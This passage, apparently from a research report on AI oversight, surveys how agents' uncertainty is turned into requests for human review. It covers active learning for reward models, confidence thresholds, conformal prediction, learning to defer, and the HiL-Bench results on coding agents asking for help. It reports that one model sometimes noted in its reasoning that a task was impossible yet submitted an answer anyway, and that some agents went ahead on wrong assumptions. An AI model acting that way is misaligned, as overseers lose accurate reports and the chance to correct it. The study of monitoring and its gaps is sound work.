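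Gleave and Irving tried the approach on language. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. The model could receive 4,096 labels. For each one, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one with the highest score. They tested three scores:

- how close the predicted probability was to 50%;
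- the variance across an ensemble;
- Thompson sampling, which here selects whatever a randomly chosen member of the ensemble rates highest.

Over five runs with different random seeds, none of the three did significantly better than random choice.

To find out why, they trained another model on the full set of about 93,000 human comparisons and used it in place of the human labellers. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, so they could measure the error of every prediction without noise from the labels. They checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where its errors were largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship) was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at best 0.36, with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on the human data, but disagreement poorly predicted which ones were wrong.

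Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer, and fine-tuning (further training on a small specialised dataset) leaves such copies close to the original, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues used small networks that did not start from a shared pretrained model. If Gleave and Irving are right, the same closeness to a pretrained model that lets fine-tuning work with few labels also removes the disagreement that active learning needs. They suggest pretraining several models separately, but did not test this.

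Some pairs of summaries were also so evenly matched that people's answers were close to random, and a score based on closeness to 50% favours those pairs. The experiment covered only one task and chose among existing summaries instead of generating more informative pairs, so it may understate what active learning can do.

Later experiments used larger language models, and many used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes a method that matched ordinary DPO with about half the human labels. The method uses a human label only when the model is uncertain. Otherwise it trains on the preference the model predicts, so a confident error becomes training data without anyone having seen it.

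*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active rule chose the prompts on which the model was least sure what to write, and then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and it made each round of selection and training about 20 times slower. The extra computing time might be acceptable if each label took an expert ten minutes, but only if the model learned more from those labels than from random ones.

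Active selection helped stabilise a weak model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection with one of the automated judges lowered its general benchmark scores by about 10 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the scores hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rules and got large gains from some of them. Thirty language models answered each prompt, a selection rule chose two of the answers, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the judged pairs to fine-tune a model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark score over the starting model.

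| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | The best and the worst answer according to random draws from the reward estimates | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than random for fine-tuning and about equal for reward models. Choosing pairs with large gaps was much better for fine-tuning, where 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. They explain that a clear contrast gives a cleaner training signal than a comparison between two similarly strong answers. Their labels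 came from a language model, so the experiment does not show how well the selection rules work when human reviewers disagree.

Other researchers recommend the opposite. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, prefer moderate gaps and broad coverage of different kinds of answer. *ActiveDPO* (2025) warns that as a reward model improves, it will already rank many pairs with large predicted gaps correctly, so labelling them will add little.

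The disagreement arises partly because the labels serve different purposes. A reward model learns little from a label it could have predicted, but fine-tuning can use an obvious pair as an example of what to write and what to avoid. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table. However, DeltaUCB adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated gap, so it favours answers whose quality is poorly known as well as large gaps.

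The pool of candidates probably matters too. Oh and colleagues also chose large gaps, but both answers in each pair came from the model they were training. Melikidze and colleagues had answers from thirty models of very different ability, so choosing well could help much more.

Two further results suggest that a selection rule may work in one system but not in another. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) used a reward model to pick the 10% of prompts with the most varied predicted preferences. Training on human labels for only those prompts gave higher scores than training on the full set (34.3, 37.0 and 30.3 on three measures, against at most 32.5, 36.5 and 29.1). Selecting prompts by this variance also beat selecting them by reward gap, most clearly when the reward model was small and unreliable. In *ActiveDPO*'s experiments, the best dataset for one language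 model was the worst for another.

Active selection looks more dependable in simulated control tasks, though the gains vary. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), agents requested feedback on their most uncertain actions. They learned faster in most tasks, including controlling blood glucose in a diabetes simulator, but the feedback came from simulated trainers. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain clips gave only a modest gain over random choice, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found longer clips more useful per question. An overseer might therefore gain more from seeing the steps around a decision than from a better rule for choosing which decisions to review.

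Information gain depends on the learner's current beliefs, so false beliefs can misdirect its choice of questions. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then draw false conclusions about people and use its first questions to correct those conclusions. Merker and colleagues had the robot identify neglected features from the demonstrations and discard its conclusions about them before asking any questions. In simulation, this improved results over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any single case was 30.8%.

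In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to focus on improved the results further. However, if the robot misclassifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what it had learned correctly.

An overseer whose approval predictor is a fine-tuned language model therefore has no strong reason to assume that active selection will reduce the number of reviews needed. Some of the budget has to go to random review anyway to maintain the sampling floor, and the overseer could use those verdicts to test fairly whether the predictor learns more from selected reviews than from random ones.

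### Instructive decisions and dangerous ones

The most informative decision to review may not be the most harmful one. Suppose the agent in the running case is about to issue an unusual $20 refund. Half the ensemble predicts a 90% chance of approval and half predicts 10%, so a verdict would provide 0.53 bits of information. The agent is also about to delete the only copy of an archive worth $1 million. Every member of the ensemble predicts a 98% chance of approval for the deletion, so the information gain from reviewing it is zero. Even if 98% is exactly right, the expected loss from the deletion is $20,000, a thousand times the most the refund could lose.

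Teaching the agent and stopping harmful actions also differ in when review is useful. In Krueger and colleagues' setting, the agent takes the action whether or not it asks to see the reward, so an answer can only improve later decisions. On the last day before the company retires the agent, teaching it has almost no value, but stopping a harmful deletion is as valuable as ever. The agent also has no reason to ask about a step that every policy includes, because the answer can't change which policy is best. If that step is dangerous, an overseer at an approval gate could still stop the agent altogether.

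Repeated mistakes have a similar effect. If 50 of the week's 100 harmful decisions are nearly identical, the predictor may learn almost everything about the rest from verdicts on the first few. Further reviews would then teach it little, but each unreviewed copy still causes harm until the company updates the agent.

Scores based on the value of the final policy are more likely to select decisions where review would prevent harm as well as teach the reward model. Information Directed Reward Learning gives priority to uncertainty about large differences in total reward, so a possible million-dollar loss would raise a question's priority if the reward model were uncertain about it. In the archive example, the members all make the same prediction, so there is almost no uncertainty. A score based on their disagreement would not select the deletion, even if the overseer would certainly have refused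 it. The deletion would reach the overseer only if the sampling floor happened to select it or if a rule sent every irreversible deletion for review regardless of the predictor's output.

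## How does a model's uncertainty become a request for review?

The most direct way to use a model's uncertainty is to set a confidence threshold above which the agent acts and below which it requests a review. Statistical methods can set this threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. But if the confidence score is bad at separating right decisions from wrong ones, meeting that rate takes very many reviews. In tests in early 2026, coding agents that could decide when to ask for help usually failed to ask, although newer models have scored much higher.

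### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the agent in the running case chooses between "issue", "refuse" and "ask for a receipt", the probability of the option it picks can serve as its confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this for robots that plan in words. The system has a language model propose several next steps, labels them with letters, and uses the probability the model gives each letter.

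Entropy, the measure used above for yes-or-no answers, also takes the rejected options into account. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to issuing a refund. If refusing gets the other 30%, the entropy is 0.61 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If refusing gets 20% and asking for a receipt gets 10%, the entropy rises to 0.80 nats, although the top probability is still 70%.

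Some companies do not give users access to their models' token probabilities. Users can instead prompt the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had models state a probability for every possible answer, which also lets users calculate an entropy.

Another way to estimate confidence without access to probabilities is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer. Because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, a variant called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy over the groups. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed, and all the samples can be wrong. When Ren and colleagues ran a robot's language model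 20 times with varied prompts, sometimes none of the runs gave the right action.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, devised a form of sampling for models that predict human preferences, so it suits an approval predictor well. Their method shows the model five past judgments by one human annotator and has it judge a new case. It repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the five sets of probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

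The last common signal comes from inside the network. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these for past decisions, label each decision right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. The probe usually multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A probe takes little compute to run and can pick up information that is missing from the model's answer. But it requires access to the network and labeled decisions to train on, and it learns only what distinguished right from wrong in those past cases.

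Jung and colleagues tested several signals on GPT-4-turbo, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers most people preferred. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a puzzle in which it had to pick the piece a person described. The table gives each signal's AUROC and its calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

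| Task | Signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Output probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Preferences | Stated confidence | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Preferences | Simulated annotators | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Puzzle | Output probability | 53.4% | 0.442 | 0.644 |
| Puzzle | Output probability, rescaled | 53.4% | 0.157 | 0.623 |
| Puzzle | Stated probabilities | 53.4% | 0.152 | 0.648 |

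Stated confidence was nearly useless for ranking the preference judgments but slightly better than output probability on the puzzle, so neither is the safer choice in general. Sampling takes more computation but does not guarantee a better score. Jung and colleagues also tried semantic entropy and found that it was mostly no better than output probability or stated confidence. With a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, output probability had an AUROC of 0.457 on the same preference task, worse than chance.

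### Choosing a threshold

Let c be the model's confidence in a decision and λ the threshold. The agent acts on its own if c ≥ λ and requests a review if c < λ. A higher λ means more reviews and fewer errors among the decisions the agent handles alone.

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed how to set λ when both errors and refusals have a known cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a review costs r, and the agent's decision is right with probability *p*. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × L. A review is therefore worth its cost when (1 − *p*) × L is greater than r, which means when

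*p* < 1 − r/L.

If a review costs $20 and a wrong refund costs $100, the agent should request a review whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. For deleting an archive worth $1 million, the threshold is 99.998%. In the previous section, every member of the ensemble gave the deletion a 98% chance of approval. Chow's rule would therefore send it to the overseer, even though the verdict would not improve the predictor. A single threshold for all decisions makes sense only if all errors cost about the same.

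The calculation assumes that the overseer always catches a wrong decision. If the overseer catches only half of the wrong refunds, a review prevents half as much loss, and the threshold falls to 60%. If the budget is fixed at 1,000 reviews a week, the company should instead rank decisions by expected loss, (1 − *p*) × L, and review the top 1,000, whatever a review costs.

Chow's rule needs *p* to be the true probability of being right, so a badly calibrated score makes it unreliable. On the puzzle, GPT-4.1's output probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its choices were right. With a threshold of 80%, at least six in seven of those choices would have gone ahead without review.

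### Why calibration is not enough

A model's scores can be perfectly calibrated even if every decision gets the same score. But every decision then falls on the same side of any threshold, so the agent requests review of either all of them or none.

Researchers plot a curve of error against coverage, the share of cases the model handles alone. They sort the cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each make 1,000 decisions and get 100 wrong. Model A always gives 90% confidence. Model B gives 99% to 800 decisions, of which 8 are wrong, and 54% to the other 200, of which 92 are wrong.

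| Share handled alone | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

An overseer who can review 200 decisions would catch 92 errors by reviewing model B's least confident ones. With model A, the overseer would have to choose at random and would catch about 20.

Calibration can also improve without making the confidence score better at finding errors. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled GPT-4.1's output probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. A constant of 16.5 lowered average confidence from 97% to 53%, matching the model's accuracy, and cut the calibration error by almost two thirds. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers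 from errors, fell from 0.644 to 0.623.

When harms are rare, reviewing the least confident decisions catches few of them, even if the confidence score has a respectable AUROC. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 decisions are harmful, the confidence scores of harmful and harmless decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the overseer reviews the 1,000 least confident decisions. The number of harmful decisions caught depends on the AUROC as follows.

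| AUROC | Harmful decisions caught |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 82 |

Most of the signals that Jung and Poelitz and their colleagues tested would be in the upper half of this table. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a score that performs poorly overall may still put a few harmful decisions at the very bottom. A review budget of 1% uses only that end of the ranking, and the AUROC gives little information about performance there.

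### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases and guarantees a maximum error rate without assuming that the model is calibrated. It works as follows for a model that chooses between labelled options, with 199 calibration cases and 5% allowed error:

1. For each calibration case, find out which option was right.
2. Score the case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If the model gave it 90%, the score is 0.1.
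3. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest and take the 190th, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. In each new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 199 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions among theirs. In 190 of those positions, it is no higher than the 190th-lowest of the 199 scores, so the right option is among those kept. The chance of keeping the right option is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model's probabilities are, but it holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

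Ren and colleagues built a robot planner called KnowNo that uses this method. If a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter and the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it should ask which bowl. The language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the conformal method leaves more than one option, a person chooses between them or stops the robot. For a task with several steps, the system scores the whole sequence by the step in which the model has the least confidence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

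The 95% in the worked example is an average over all possible calibration sets. For any particular set of 199 cases, the true rate typically differs from 95% by one or two percentage points. KnowNo therefore used 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter threshold, chosen so that the target rate holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

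In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences. The target success rate was 75%. Without help, the robot completed 38% of the tasks. With KnowNo, it chose the right plan in 76% of tasks and completed 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. With a simpler rule, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely options until the total passes a threshold, the robot needed help at 72% of steps to reach the same share of correct plans.

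A kitchen robot with a target of 85% chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can perceive the objects correctly and carry out the action, and that the person always gives the right answer.

When GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, replaced the original language model, the robot's plans in the kitchen were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of cases in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%. Conformal prediction compensates for a poor score by requesting more reviews, so a company can set its error rate or its number of reviews, but not both.

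The method is also hard to apply to rare failures. The agent in the running case already has an error rate of 0.1%, so a target of 5% would require no reviews. To guarantee 0.01%, the calibration set would need at least 9,999 cases, because with fewer, no score is high enough to use as the cut-off. Reviewing that many would take all of the overseer's review capacity for ten weeks. The guarantee is also an average over all decisions, so it can hold even if one kind of decision always fails. If the 300 weekly decisions that can destroy data all went wrong, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, against a target of 5%.

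KnowNo limits failures as a share of all cases, including those where a person helped. If the robot asks for help in 60% of cases and every failure happens in the other 40%, an overall failure rate of 5% means 12.5% of its unassisted decisions are wrong. Jung and colleagues limit the error rate among the cases the model decides alone, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know.

Their method starts with the highest possible threshold and gradually lowers it. At each threshold, it counts the calibration cases that pass and how many of them the model got wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level. It stops before that limit exceeds the target. Suppose 200 cases pass and the model is wrong on 12, or 6%. With 90% confidence, the true error rate is below about 9%, which meets a target of 10%. If the model were wrong on 18, or 9%, the upper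 limit would be about 12%, and the threshold would be too low.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 calibration cases. When judging summaries, the model had to agree with the human majority at least 90% of the time. The method met this target in 90.8% of the splits, consistent with its 90% confidence level, and decided 55.7% of cases. Setting the threshold to 90%, as if GPT-4's confidence were perfectly calibrated, met the target in 42.0% of the splits. On chatbot conversations, where the target was 85%, the method met it in 91.0% of the splits and the uncalibrated threshold met it in 0.1%.

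Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration cases also worked only about half the time with GPT-4. A threshold that just meets the target on 500 calibration cases is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on new cases.

To save money, the system tries a cheap model first and passes the case to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. This is like adding a reviewer between the agent and the overseer. In the chatbot test, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. But the system left 36.8% of cases undecided, and at that rate the overseer in the running case would receive 36,800 decisions a week. When GPT-4 judged all of these conversations, it agreed with people on only about 78% of them, so this was a much harder task than issuing routine refunds.

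People also tended to disagree more on the undecided cases. In a sample of the conversations, an average of 90% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the system decided, compared with 82% on the undecided ones. Some of the system's uncertainty is therefore aleatoric, and a single overseer's verdict may not resolve it.

### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

Most agents have no explicit threshold. They have a tool for asking questions, and the model decides when to use it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how well this works in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). They took 300 tasks that leading models could already do, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, and planted 1,131 gaps in the instructions, three to five per task. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% ambiguous requests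 and 22% contradictions. One database task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.

The agents could call a tool named ask_human, which used another language model to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targeted one of the gaps, the tool returned the missing information. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question". The agents could not solve any task without filling every gap, and the answers were too specific to guess.

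The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. It also shows the share of gaps the model asked about and the share of its questions that targeted a gap.

| Model | Tasks | Solved, full information | Solved, must ask | Gaps found | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
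| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

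An agent can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four only 14% of the time. The benchmark is therefore a severe test, though work with several hidden requirements is hard for the same reason.

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps found and the share of questions on target. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them on target, would score 14.5%. The highest score among the four models in the table was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on SQL. Because every task contains gaps, the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone when nothing was missing.

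Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL instructions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An overseer who answers questions only at the start would miss most of the gaps.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and usually worked from a wrong assumption, so a confidence threshold would probably not have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible as specified, then submitted an answer anyway instead of asking about the problem.

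Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one kind, either SQL or software. The model earned 0.3 points for each question on target and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned the share of gaps it had found. The trained model found more gaps, asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

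These rewards contain a version of Chow's rule. In a task with four gaps, a new question that is on target earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of being on target. A company that valued its reviewers' time more could raise the penalty for irrelevant questions, and the trained agent should then ask less often.

Instructions also change how readily an agent asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up, tested commercial coding agents on the same tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of the tasks with its default settings. Stronger instructions, including a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, raised this to 53% and the average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to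 a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code. The tasks and the model stayed the same, so the number of requests an overseer receives depends heavily on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model's uncertainty.

Newer models do much better. In June 2026, the best model on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Claude Opus 4.7, solved about 28% of tasks. By October, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These scores are probably also percentages of tasks solved, as in the earlier ranking. If so, models failed to ask largely because of a gap in training that developers have since narrowed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the gain may reflect practice on similar problems.

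### When doubt does not follow error

An agent that asks for review whenever it is uncertain will still miss errors if its uncertainty rises in the wrong cases. Poelitz and colleagues examined this in a puzzle study published in September 2026. A person who can see a target pattern describes one piece at a time, and a model that can see 24 pieces but not the target must pick the piece described. The researchers compared GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, measuring each model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it stated for the 24 pieces.

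Entropy rose as the descriptions became vaguer, from 1.29 nats for the most detailed to 2.77 nats for the vaguest, while the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. A model that considered 16 of the pieces equally likely would have an entropy of 2.77 nats, compared with 1.29 nats for about four pieces.

Adding similar pieces to the board, by contrast, raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed entropy. The models often moved most of their probability from the right piece to a single lookalike, rather than dividing it among the similar pieces to reflect the ambiguity. In those cases they were almost as confident in the wrong choice as they had been in the right one, so a threshold on entropy would miss many of these errors.

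Across all the models' choices, entropy only weakly distinguished wrong from right, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66. Flagging every choice with above-median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong ones but would also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones. The models seldom requested clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's requests were somewhat well targeted. They came on 22% of the turns on which the model in the original recordings had picked the wrong piece, and on 11% of those on which it had picked the right one.

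Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether warnings based on this signal would help people. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 reported placing a piece, and asked whether they would accept the move. Most participants could not see the board.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
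| Description plus warnings on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus warnings when the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

The researchers based the warnings in the third row on their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no real system has. The warnings based on entropy made participants reject more wrong moves than the description alone did, but also far more right ones. The model's stated confidence in its choice had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, so it was no better than a coin flip at identifying the wrong ones.

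## How does learning to defer choose, and how do the methods' choices differ?

Learning to defer estimates how likely the agent and the overseer each are to be right, and sends a decision to the overseer only when the overseer is more likely to be right. A confidence threshold, by contrast, considers only the agent. If learning to defer also accounts for the harm a mistake would do, it favours sending decisions where that harm would be large. It can still miss errors the agent is confident about, because it has to estimate the agent's reliability from the agent's own confidence or from the few decisions that people have already reviewed.

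### Comparing the agent with the overseer

The term "learning to defer" comes from *Predict Responsibly*, which Madras and colleagues published in 2018. Earlier methods let a model decline to decide a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of what happened next. Madras and colleagues took into account the person who then decides the case, who also makes mistakes and may be biased. A large literature followed. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues selected 63 papers on learning to defer for their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*.

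Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that produces the fewest errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right and *q* the probability that the overseer's answer would be right. The system should defer if

*q* ≥ *p*.

Suppose the model is 60% sure about a refund. A confidence threshold of 80% would send it for review. But if overseers get only 55% of such refunds right, perhaps because nobody can check the customer's story, deferring would add errors. Now suppose the model is 97% sure about a change to a contract, and a lawyer would get such changes right 99.9% of the time. Deferring would reduce errors, even though the model is nearly certain.

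The overseer may also have information that the model lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone. In that case, more training on the agent's own data would not close the gap between *q* and *p*.

Deferring is worthwhile when (*q* − *p*) × *L* is greater than *r*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the AI and the overseer are right, *L* is the cost of a wrong decision, and *r* is the cost of a review. If the overseer is always right, *q* is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule.

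### Training the model and the deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag train one network to answer and to defer. The network gives a score to every possible answer and one more to "defer", then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. Each training example needs the right answer, *y*, and the overseer's answer, *m*. The loss on that example is

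−log s(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log s(defer),

where s is the share and the bracket is 1 if the overseer was right and 0 otherwise.

If the overseer was wrong, only the first term counts, and training raises the share of the right answer. If the overseer was right, training pushes up the shares of both the right answer and "defer", though a larger share for one leaves less for the other. Over many similar decisions, the loss is lowest when each answer's share equals its probability of being right divided by 1 + *q*, and the share of "defer" is *q*/(1 + *q*).

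Suppose "issue" is the right answer for 70% of similar refunds and "refuse" for 30%, and the overseer is right 80% of the time. The shares settle at 39% for "issue", 17% for "refuse" and 44% for "defer", so the system defers. If the overseer is right only 60% of the time, "issue" gets 44% and "defer" 38%, so the agent issues the refund. Both results match the rule *q* ≥ *p*. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the results always match this rule if the network is flexible enough and training finds the true minimum.

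The shares are not probabilities of being right, so *q* has to be calculated from them. Here, dividing 44% by the remaining 56% gives 0.8. According to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma et al., 2023), this loss lets a calibration error in one estimate spread to the others. The paper also studies a loss that avoids this problem in theory but involves trade-offs in practice.

Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where training the model jointly with the deferral rule works better than training it alone. The simpler, separate approach trains a second model to predict when the overseer is right and compares the two models' outputs. In their case, the data contain two groups, and the model can only use a straight line to separate right answers from wrong ones. The overseer handles the larger group perfectly, partly thanks to information the model lacks. Training the model alone produces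 the line with the fewest errors across both groups, which fits neither. Joint training leaves the larger group to the overseer, so the line can fit the smaller one well. Their method can strengthen this effect by putting less weight on the model's fit to cases the overseer already gets right.

That solution sends at least half of all cases to the overseer, but the overseer in the running example can take only 1%. A model that had learned to leave file edits to the overseer would have to make nearly all of them itself, and it would make them badly.

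Adding a review cost to the loss discourages deferral, but it can also make the model underfit, or learn too little from the data. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) found that existing losses can encourage underfitting when the cost of deferral is high. This can happen with Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, which gives each option a weight equal to the worst option's cost minus its own. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.5, and the overseer gets a case wrong. Deferring then costs 1.5, more than any other option, so the right answer has a weight of 1.5 and each wrong answer has a weight of 0.5. With ten possible answers, the nine wrong ones have a combined weight of 4.5, three times that of the right one.

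Joint training can also fail to find a good solution when one exists. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that earlier methods can make many errors even when a simple linear model and a linear deferral rule would together make none. It also proves that finding a good pair of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly.

A company that rents its language model from another firm may be unable to retrain it. The two-stage version of learning to defer, which Mao, Mohri and colleagues analyse in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trains the model first and a separate deferral function afterwards. The company could, for example, estimate *p* and *q* from past decisions and defer where the difference is large enough. Mozannar and Sontag's objection to separate training matters less here, because a fixed model cannot adapt to the overseer.

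The two-stage version also works well when the review budget changes. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (2026) ranks cases by the expected benefit of delegating them, so the company can review the top 1,000 this week and the top 500 next week without retraining.

### Verdicts only on reviewed decisions

Both versions need data on how often the overseer is right. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that these data are often impossible to get, because the method may require a human prediction for every case, or correct answers from a source other than those same humans. Collecting the data also uses up reviews before the rule has saved any. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), earlier work mostly did not account for this.

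The need for independent answers is a particular problem in AI oversight. If the overseer's verdict defines the right answer, *q* is 1 for every decision, and the method cannot identify the decisions that the overseer judges badly. The company therefore has to distinguish the overseer's verdict after a ten-minute review from the verdict the overseer would reach with much more time. It could have a panel spend a day on each of a few randomly chosen decisions and count how often the ten-minute verdict was right.

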